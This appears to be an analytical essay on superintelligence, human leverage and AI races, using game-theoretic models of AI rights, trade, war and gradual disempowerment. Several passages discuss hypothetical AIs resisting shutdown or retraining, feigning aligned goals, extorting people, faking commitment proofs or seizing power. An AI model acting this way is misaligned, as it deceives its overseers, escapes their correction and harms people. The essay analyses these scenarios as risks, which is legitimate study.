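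These examples leave out a great deal, above all the possibility that AIs will seize what humans already own. The 0 that humans can secure alone could mean that they keep their homes, farms and lake but gain nothing more. With the same arithmetic, it could also mean that they have nothing at all and may starve, because the 100 that the AIs can secure together includes all of humanity's property. The examples also treat value as something the parties can divide like money, and they assume that the AIs don't care about humans. AIs that did care might let humans keep their land because they would give up so little by doing so.

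Humans may also have leverage because they could do damage. If human resistance would destroy 20 of the 100 points the AIs could otherwise secure together, the AIs can count on only 80 without human consent, and humans could get up to 25 in the core. As with nuclear deterrence, this works only if the threat is credible and the AIs can't disarm people first.

In section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who could make no such threat. They lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. In his view, the creatures could have no property or other rights that their masters had to respect.

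If Hume is right, people facing a superintelligence with decisive power would depend on its kindness. He could count on some kindness in his example because the masters were human, but an AI may have none. Many people will think he is wrong about justice, since infants have rights even though they can't make anyone fear their resentment. This is a good objection to his account of what the strong owe the weak, but it doesn't make a superintelligence any more likely to give people what it owes them.

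### The case for peaceful trade

Before any AI has decisive power, people have more to bargain with. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people could use this period to make peace more profitable than war. It proposes that AIs with roughly human abilities should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. The proposal is meant to protect humans, whether or not AIs can suffer.

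Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals only partly match its own, and the AI has good reason to resist. They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.

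A treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. A single attack is worth far more than that, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001.

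Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that the parties care less about later gains, and say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. This is too optimistic. Suppose each exchange has a chance *q* of being the last. The expected number of exchanges is 1/*q*, so trade is worth 3/*q* in total, which is more than 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.0006. If *q* is 0.001, trade is worth 3,000 and attacking is better, even if trade could continue indefinitely. Discounting later gains has the same effect. They don't mean their figures to be realistic, but the result matters for their proposal, because an AI that expects soon to have no use for humans also expects trade to end soon.

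Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, each side has to trust the other. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade and *p* the chance that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worth *pV*, since a side that holds back gets nothing if it is attacked, while attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). If *V* is 6,000, holding back is better only when *p* is above 0.5, but if *V* is 10,000, it is better whenever *p* is above about 0.17. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would also help with trust, by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

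The case for trade rests partly on evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of wars between countries also find that trade is associated with peace. This is reasonable evidence about groups of people who have similar abilities and can't easily replace each other, but much weaker evidence about AIs, which can copy themselves and may learn to do everything their trading partners do.

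The forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that legal rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people. An AI whose owner can shut it down for having the wrong goals will pretend to have the right ones. An AI that wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them if it were allowed to own property. This would be safer for it than theft or fraud, as long as it had only about human ability.

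A reader replied that this was like giving burglars money so they won't sneak in at night. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for ways to get it. If owning property gets it more paperclips, owning property and secretly starting a pandemic might get it even more. The reader imagined an AI that could expect to double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed its human business partners, but had a 40% chance of getting caught. If being caught means losing everything, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead. To deter it, people would have to catch such an AI more than half the time.

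The essay's author answered that different values don't make conflict inevitable. He cited James Fearon's work, which explains wars between rational parties as failures to bargain, since both sides could do better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. The reader replied that such an agreement could amount to extortion. People might pay the AI not to release a pandemic, and five minutes later it or another AI could demand much more. The reader also thought that human societies work largely because people badly want to fit in, which AIs may not. Rights could still be useful despite this objection, since an AI with property has something to lose, but people would need good ways of detecting crimes by AIs.

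### When people's land is worth more than their work

Salib and Goldstein's proposal protects people in the long run only if AIs keep wanting something from them. Economists' standard argument is that people could still be hired even once AIs could do every job better, because people would have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they would give up less to do them than AIs would.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer charges clients $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might be better than people at repairing computers. If controlling repair robots takes computing time away from finding primes, the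 AI may do better to hire people for the repairs and give them something it can produce easily in return, such as a vaccine formula.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky accepts the economics but replies that it assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. After cars became common, owners didn't always find it worth buying hay to keep a horse alive. European settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land Native Americans lived on.

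The lawyer and the accountant can show the difference. Suppose the accountant works in an office that would earn the lawyer an extra $600 an hour if she had it. Taking it would mean doing her own tax return, which would lose her the $200 she saves by hiring the accountant, but she would still be $400 better off. She doesn't take it because the law stops her. In general, a party that is able to take what another owns, and cares only about its own gain, will prefer trade only if

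gains from trade + cost of taking > value of what it could take

Comparative advantage means there can be gains from trade, but it doesn't make those gains larger than the value of the land, water and sunlight people need to live.

Salib and Goldstein accept this. They say that if an AI is limited by energy, its best course may be to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But people don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI with plenty of energy and too few chips could hire people, pay them in energy and save its chips for more valuable work. A more capable AI would get more out of each chip, which could make hiring people even more worthwhile.

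The disagreement is therefore mostly about which resource will be scarce. Chips could be scarce for a while, but an AI can build factories to make more of them, and it will have reason to continue until something else runs short. That will probably be energy, land or materials, all of which people need. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. Even then, an AI with unlimited aims would presumably find uses for the extra energy too.

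If a superintelligence with decisive power wanted people's labour, it could also force them to work and give them only enough to live on, instead of hiring them or letting them starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI powerful enough to lose nothing by fighting, and with no limits on what it can do, would have no reason to cooperate. Trade is therefore a way for people to keep a say while the Power premise is still false, but it protects them much less if the premise becomes true.

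### Bargains that stop being worth keeping

An agreement that both sides like today may also fail because one of them will soon be stronger. Goldstein examines this problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* for AIs with roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because models of strategy explain little about conflicts as one-sided as humans stepping on ant-hills.

Goldstein uses a model from political science in which two sides either divide resources or fight over them. Suppose, following an example in Salib and Goldstein's article, that fighting would destroy 20% of the resources and that each side has an equal chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Because war is wasteful, such a division exists as long as the two sides agree about their chances. If each believes it has a 70%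 chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AIs, because their abilities are hard to measure and they may analyse information very differently from people.

Even if both sides agree on the AI's chance of winning a war, they may still fight if that chance is going to change. Suppose everyone expects it to rise from 50% to 90% next year, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Next year the AI could expect 72% from war, so it would accept no division that left people more than 28%. If people fight now, they can expect 40%. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal division to fighting now, but the AI would have a reason to break it next year, and nobody could make it keep its word. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and the AI has a reason to attack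 before they do. Rendall and colleagues also describe the danger that each side might strike first even though both would rather cooperate.

Goldstein expects large and sudden shifts of this kind, because AIs' abilities sometimes jump as developers add data and computing power, and because AIs may improve themselves. He also thinks it would be hard to limit a war. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities, civilians or prisoners because each side has its own to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians, which leaves little for the two sides to exchange. He suggests giving AIs some territory, letting them take part in democratic politics, measuring their abilities better and capping how much those abilities improve.

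The cap seems the most important of these, since a promise to share equally is much easier to keep if neither side is about to become far stronger. Salib and Goldstein similarly want to deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property or its right to trade. They suggest basing the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI become ungovernable, because the violation might not have done any harm yet. But people would have to discover the violation before the AI became too strong to punish, and a cap on all developers would probably require agreements between states.

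AIs could also use their rights to buy the means of taking over. Salib and Goldstein admit this, but think rights would reduce the danger overall, because without them an AI of moderate power would have reason to attack almost immediately. Their answer depends heavily on that assumption. If developers could instead keep such AIs under control for many years, giving them money and legal protection could make them impossible to control.

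The commitments that Yudkowsky expects AIs to make to each other would solve the problem of shifting power if people could verify them. If an AI could prove that it would still share equally after it became stronger, it would not need to fight people who believed the proof. People's inability to check such a proof therefore also hurts the AI, at least while it is weak enough to fear them. It would then have a reason to help people understand the proof, though it would have the same reason to offer them a convincing fake.

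### Losing leverage without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose their leverage without a war or a broken agreement. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. As AI systems take over more of what people do, institutions need people less.

Suppose people do 60% of a country's work and pay 80% of its taxes. If they stop working, most production stops and the government soon runs out of money, so it has a strong reason to listen to them. Now suppose AI systems gradually take over until people do 2% of the work and pay 5% of the taxes. A strike is still legal but has little effect. People also have leverage as police and soldiers, because a ruler who depends on them has to worry that they will disobey. Machines that always obey would remove that worry. In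 the coalition example, the amount that humans add falls from 5 to 0, and the most they can get in the core falls with it.

Each step may seem reasonable to whoever takes it. A company replaces workers because its competitors have done so, and a government taxes the companies that now earn most of the money. Going back could also be difficult, because people lose skills they no longer practise. Besides the radiologists, Trivedi and colleagues mention research on pilots whose flying gets worse when they rely heavily on autopilot. If the same happened to engineers and administrators, a threat to withdraw from AI systems would become less credible each year.

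Aligning each system separately might not be enough to prevent this. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system can do exactly what its makers specified and still contribute to a bad result when it interacts with others. Their example is recommendation algorithms that polarise people as a by-product of holding their attention. They also say that institutions such as markets and courts depend on people's acceptance, and break down when people who no longer see them as legitimate resist or withdraw. But withdrawal can break an institution only if it needs the people who withdraw. A market in which AI companies trade mainly with each other might continue after people withdraw.

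The evidence for gradual disempowerment is indirect. Studies of pilots and pricing algorithms show that particular mechanisms exist, but machines don't yet do nearly all the work in any country, so nobody has observed whether a government would keep serving people if they did. The mechanism is plausible, and the most uncertain parts are how far it would go and whether anything else would protect people.

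Human work might not lose its value. Salib and Goldstein point out that when some industries become very efficient, their products get cheaper and the remaining industries can make up a larger share of the economy. Agriculture and manufacturing, for example, became more productive in the twentieth century, and their shares of the economy shrank. If people kept working in whatever AI couldn't do cheaply, they might earn a growing share of total income, which would preserve much of their leverage. But this requires AI to leave some valuable work for people, and a superintelligence may not.

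It is also unclear whether people need economic leverage at all, because laws and habits can protect people whose labour a state doesn't need. Retired people do little paid work, but governments still respond to them because they vote. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and gas, which needs few workers, and it still serves its citizens well. However, retired people have children and former colleagues who work, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Neither case shows that voting rights would survive for long if no voter had anything the state needed.

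People could also live on what they own, for instance as shareholders in AI companies. They might be very rich, but they would depend on courts and police to protect their property. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies can't vote, yet governments rarely tax them to ruin because that would end the benefits of trading with them. These companies are protected because they are useful, so their example is less encouraging for shareholders who contribute nothing than for AIs that want rights from humans.

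Gradual disempowerment could therefore make line 5 true even if the Power premise is false. But it would take time, and people would keep some leverage for most of it. While a government still needs their work and taxes, they can demand laws that keep people in charge of the courts, the army and the vote. Such laws would be much harder to win once strikes no longer put pressure on the government.

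## Human choices about whether, when and by whom it is built

People have the most leverage over a superintelligence before it exists, because they are the ones who have to build it. The Inevitability premise is that humans cannot affect whether a superintelligence comes into existence or which one does, which would make this leverage worthless. People often make a similar claim when they say that if one company or country stops, another will carry on.

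That may be true of each company and country separately but not of all of them together. An engineer who resigns or a government that halts its own research may change nothing. But line 5 of the argument covers everything humans want and do, so Inevitability has to mean that a superintelligence would arrive even if nearly everyone wanted to prevent it and tried to.

### If nobody could control it

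Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They think AI engineers are worse prepared than the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Physicists understood the reactor, and its operators had careful safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to write such a manual.

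This can sound like support for Inevitability, because if every possible builder would cause the same disaster, humans have no useful choice among builders. But they can still choose whether to build, and that choice now matters more. Suppose a country's citizens value a superintelligence under their own government's control at 100, one under a rival's control at 50, and extinction at 0. They value carrying on without any superintelligence at 60. If loss of control means extinction, the expected values depend on the builder's chance of keeping control:

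| Chance of keeping control | Own country builds it | Rival builds it | Nobody builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

In the top row, the citizens gain nothing by beating their rival and lose 60 points if anyone builds superintelligence. In the middle row, they would rather win than lose, but they would most prefer that nobody built it. They do better by building it themselves than by living without it only when the chance of control is above 0.6. With these invented figures, people who think control is impossible have no reason to race and a strong reason to stop everyone from building it.

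Yampolskiy accepts this conclusion. According to *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he thinks rivals who understood the argument wouldn't build a superintelligence either. He recommends that companies make billions from narrow tools instead, such as a system that cures breast cancer. He doesn't think a law would be enough, because a court couldn't fine anyone once the superintelligence was in charge.

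Builders might differ in how careful they are, even if none is careful enough. If a careful project had a 0.1 chance of keeping control and a reckless one had 0.02, the citizens would gain 8 points by having the careful one in their own country, but they would still be 50 points worse off than if nothing were built. The builder's identity therefore makes only a small difference as long as every builder's chance of keeping control is poor.

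The timing also matters, because people can make their errors on weaker systems before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares say that problems like controlling a superintelligence normally take a lot of trial and error, which it would not allow. If ten more years of research raised the chance of control from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of building would rise from 50 to 80, minus whatever people lost by waiting, including deaths from diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. If nobody learnt anything during the delay, people would face the same odds ten years later.

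### If somebody could control it

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that it would matter who built superintelligence, even if the builder could control the result. He thinks the builder would lose the usual motives for mistreating people. In his example, Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt, but nobody could revolt against someone with a superintelligence that had compressed millennia of progress into a few years. There would also be too much wealth for anyone to fight over how to divide it. The builder would only have to let people enjoy that wealth and not be a sadist. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that standard, though he admits that some ideologues don't. He would not accept a lower chance of human survival to choose among the three.

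Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are much more worried. An aligned system shares the goals of some group, which they call its alignment target. Suppose the target is a town downstream that wants the water from the residents' lake. A perfectly aligned system would drain the lake, and nothing in its goals would limit how much the residents lost. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a small group could use such a system to subjugate everyone else, perhaps by manipulating people into welcoming the group as leaders. In their view, probably no human can be trusted with so much power.

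The winning country's own citizens would also be in danger. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and legislature. This would make a coup much easier. People would need the system to follow principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason they want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

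Alexander's reasoning resembles the claim that a superintelligence would spare Earth because this would take so few of its resources. His argument is more persuasive about human rulers, since almost everyone cares at least slightly about other people. But abundance removes only the motives that come from scarcity and fear. A ruler who wants everyone to share his religion, or wants his enemies' grandchildren to suffer, could achieve this more easily than ever.

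The number of people in control also matters. If 1% of people would do something terrible with such power, giving it to one person chosen at random carries a 1% risk. Giving it to a hundred randomly chosen people who could not stop one another raises the chance that at least one would misuse it to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, the others might be able to restrain anyone who misused it, which is an argument for spreading power widely. People also don't gain control at random, and a race to build superintelligence might favour the ambitious and the reckless.

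Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between preventing a system from seizing power and preventing people from misusing it. Techniques that make a system do what its makers intend will also work for makers with bad intentions, and a small amount of further training can undo a company's safety training. However, they think the trade-off could be avoided if the alignment target included everyone whose interests count morally. A partly aligned system might also be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for anyone to use in a long campaign of conquest, though they warn that partial alignment could instead combine both dangers.

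Progress in controlling AI therefore makes it more important who controls it, while failure makes it more important that nobody builds a superintelligence. In both cases, humans can affect the outcome unless something forces them to build one, and competition between states is the pressure usually suggested.

### Two descriptions of the race

Critics of a moratorium say that if the United States stopped and China continued, the United States would fall behind. China has the same reason not to stop. On this account, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

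Katzke and Futerman think this is the wrong game. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race, for three reasons.

- War: a nuclear power that was about to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A project could avoid this if the rival hadn't noticed the danger, but then there would be no race to win. It could also avoid it through secrecy, which is hard at such a scale, or if the rival expected to win, which would mean a race too close for anyone to slow down for safety.
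- Loss of control: a system that could overwhelm every army could overwhelm its owner's. It would also have to improve very fast to gain such a lead before rivals reacted, and fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- Concentrated power: the winner might destroy its own democracy in the way described above.

Good security against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

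Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, one state's results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Racing is better only if the rival races. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would always be better, and the table would show a prisoner's dilemma.

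The table also shows how much trust is enough. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9. A government that thinks its rival will probably cheat could therefore still do better by keeping the agreement. The threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to win the race. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to exceed 0.5, and if it were worth 9.9, about 0.91.

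Another of their examples shows how a cautious state could still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the United States still couldn't be certain that China wouldn't build one.

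The argument has a gap, because a government could accept both assumptions and still prefer winning to mutual restraint if it were 99% confident that it would keep control and that its rival wouldn't dare to attack. Governments may also want more than survival. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Whether a particular race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on what the people running it believe and want.

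### A model with numbers

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out when stopping is in a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four variables affect the result:

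- the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if the loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty *σ*, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

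Suppose the two states are level, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one races, the formula in the paper's appendix multiplies its odds of winning by *e* to the power 0.15/0.1, or about 4.48, which raises its chance to 0.82. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

because the racer gets 1 with probability 0.85 and −*C* with probability 0.15 if it wins, and nothing if it loses. The same method gives the other payoffs:

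| One state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and at this value of *C* it is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states would do better if both paused. When *C* is 5, in the world they call Trust, each state does better by matching its rival, so it should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above about 0.2. When *C* is 10, pausing is always better, and they call this world Safe Harmony. For evenly matched states, Preemption ends when *C* reaches about 1.59, and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.86.

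The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.88 if both states made the same choice, and that *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win without taking the risk of racing. The other state races, because the leader's pause lets it raise its chance of winning from 0.12 to 0.38. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%.

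### What the model leaves open

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and on an earlier survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. With a 15% risk, their formulas put the two boundaries at 1.59 and 8.86. With a 5% risk the boundaries are about 2.9 and 5.2, and with a 30% risk they are about 0.6 and 21. A higher risk makes it easier for two states to keep an agreement to pause, but it also makes a race harder to escape once they are in one. The model assumes that states gain speed by accepting risk, so when the risk is higher, a state that pauses alone is left further behind.

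A smaller prize helps in both respects. If the prize, *W*, is 0.7 instead of 1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can count on winning by cutting corners.

The model's pause differs from a moratorium because one state still ends up with a superintelligence, which the model assumes is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that going slowly makes anything safe at present. The difference matters to a government that cares only about independence and so counts being conquered and being wiped out equally, as 0. In the model, this government has a *C* of 0 and should race, since racing against a rival that pauses gives it a 0.69 chance of surviving as an independent state, while pausing together gives it only 0.5. Under a real moratorium, nobody builds a superintelligence and nobody is conquered,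 so if both sides keep to it, the government's chance of remaining independent is close to 1, whereas racing offers at most 0.85, even to a state that is certain to win.

This partly explains why Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about governments that mainly want to survive. They envision an agreement that neither side will build a superintelligence. An agreement to build one slowly might be much less stable, because it would leave each state afraid of losing.

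Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. In their model, each state chooses once, can't add safety measures while continuing development, and stops competing as soon as one succeeds. In reality, the loser might finish its own system a year later, with its own risk of catastrophe. Politicians also think about the next election, and more than two states may eventually compete, which would probably make restraint harder. The model doesn't estimate how likely a moratorium is, but it refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest.

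### Cheating and inspection

Even governments that want to hold back from building superintelligence need evidence that their rivals are doing the same. Katzke and Futerman describe a trade-off that has prevented many arms-control treaties. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy plan an attack. They think a treaty on military AI in general would fail, because the same programs have civilian and military uses and will be everywhere. A project to build a superintelligence should be easier to spot, since at present it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. A state could keep these separate from the computers its armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

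Katzke and Futerman also suggest that states would need little enforcement if all of them understood how dangerous a race was. Yudkowsky has called for a country to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman answer that the prospect of such a conflict may be enough of a deterrent.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz is less confident that anyone would act. He discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to deter one another from building a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Mowshowitz argues that this works only if a government believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop the government's project, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it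 from building nuclear weapons. A superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, so governments could more easily pretend that nothing was happening. He also doubts that a few months of sabotage would achieve much, and he thinks the rewards for secretly breaking an agreement would be immense.

These objections apply less to a treaty than to a system of threats, because a state that finds cheating can respond by leaving the treaty, without risking a war. But someone still has to detect the cheating in time. The largest data centres may be easy to see now, but Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers learnt to spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build a superintelligence on widely available machines.

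The number of possible builders would then grow, and the least cautious of them would determine the result. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose each group able to build a superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of going ahead despite the danger. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two such groups and about 98% with 72. Persuading people to be careful is therefore not enough if many groups are able to build one. An agreement would also have to limit that ability, for example by controlling advanced chips.

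This is the best argument for Inevitability, but it supports only a weak version of it. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails within fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and given enough time it is almost certain to fail. But it would last fifty years on average, which would give people time to learn to control a superintelligence and decide who should be in charge of it. Even if somebody was bound to build one eventually, humans would have influenced which one was built.

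Governments can do some of this without a treaty. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. If one state found a reliable way to align AI systems and published it, the others would probably adopt it. Publishing it would help only with builders who wanted to use it and were willing to take the time.

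### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

States may also race because they fear what the winner will do to them, so they could try to agree in advance on how the winner will treat the others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Both might accept because neither knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of having everything.

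This is true of any state for which each extra share of the world matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share *x* is its square root. A sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. The weaker state would do better with any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 is 0.2. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning, worth 0.8, so it would need a guaranteed share above 64% to do better. Any division that gives the weaker state between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than racing.

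Once the race is over, no such bargain exists. The winner has everything, which is worth 1 to it, and giving up a fifth would reduce that value to √0.8, or about 0.89. It would gain nothing in return, unless it cares about the loser or wants to keep its word.

The square root represents only mild caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume people are considerably more averse to risk. Under the usual formula for that degree of caution, people would take any guaranteed share, however small, over a gamble that might leave them with nothing. National leaders may be less cautious. A leader who valued shares of the world in proportion to their size would gain nothing from a deal that guaranteed a share if the race did no damage. But if racing carried a 15% chance of ruin for everyone and the deal removed it, even two such leaders would gain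 an expected 15% of the total to divide between them.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible in principle, and a state with a superintelligence could break any promise. The same kind of shift in power makes bargains between people and AIs fragile. The two states could write the division into the system's own goals, or build it together under joint control, but each would need to be able to check the goals before anyone switched it on. The deal also assumes that somebody keeps control of the superintelligence, since an uncontrolled one would have no reason to honour the states' treaty.

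The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions and more power to block them. Some other choices must also be made early, because treaties take years to negotiate, and the officials and chief executives in office when a superintelligence arrives will often have been chosen years earlier by voters and boards.

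### The state of coordination in 2026

Public support for caution is fairly strong, at least in the United States. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Roussel and colleagues report a poll by the same institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, though people can see risks in something without wanting to ban it.

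Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have also become more worried, which in their model would raise the perceived value of *C* and bring a moratorium closer. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that governments took up the subject, but weaker evidence of a continuing trend, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and creating an institute commits a government to much less than stopping its companies would.

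Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less encouraging about Washington. They quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite press reports from September 2026 in which he played down calls for a slowdown. His administration and other critics of regulation warn that regulation would let competitors get ahead. But the American government hasn't consistently treated AI as a race. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests it doesn't believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence will rule the world.

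Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. It doesn't publicly talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser rules. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a secret Chinese project would also produce few public signs, but a project large enough to succeed would be hard to hide.

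China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a government that sees a 0.2 chance of restraint by its rival should hold back. If it hears that a race is unavoidable and lowers its estimate to 0.05, it should race, and its rival will then have good reason to do the same. Believing that a race is unavoidable can therefore help cause one, even when both governments would have preferred to stop.
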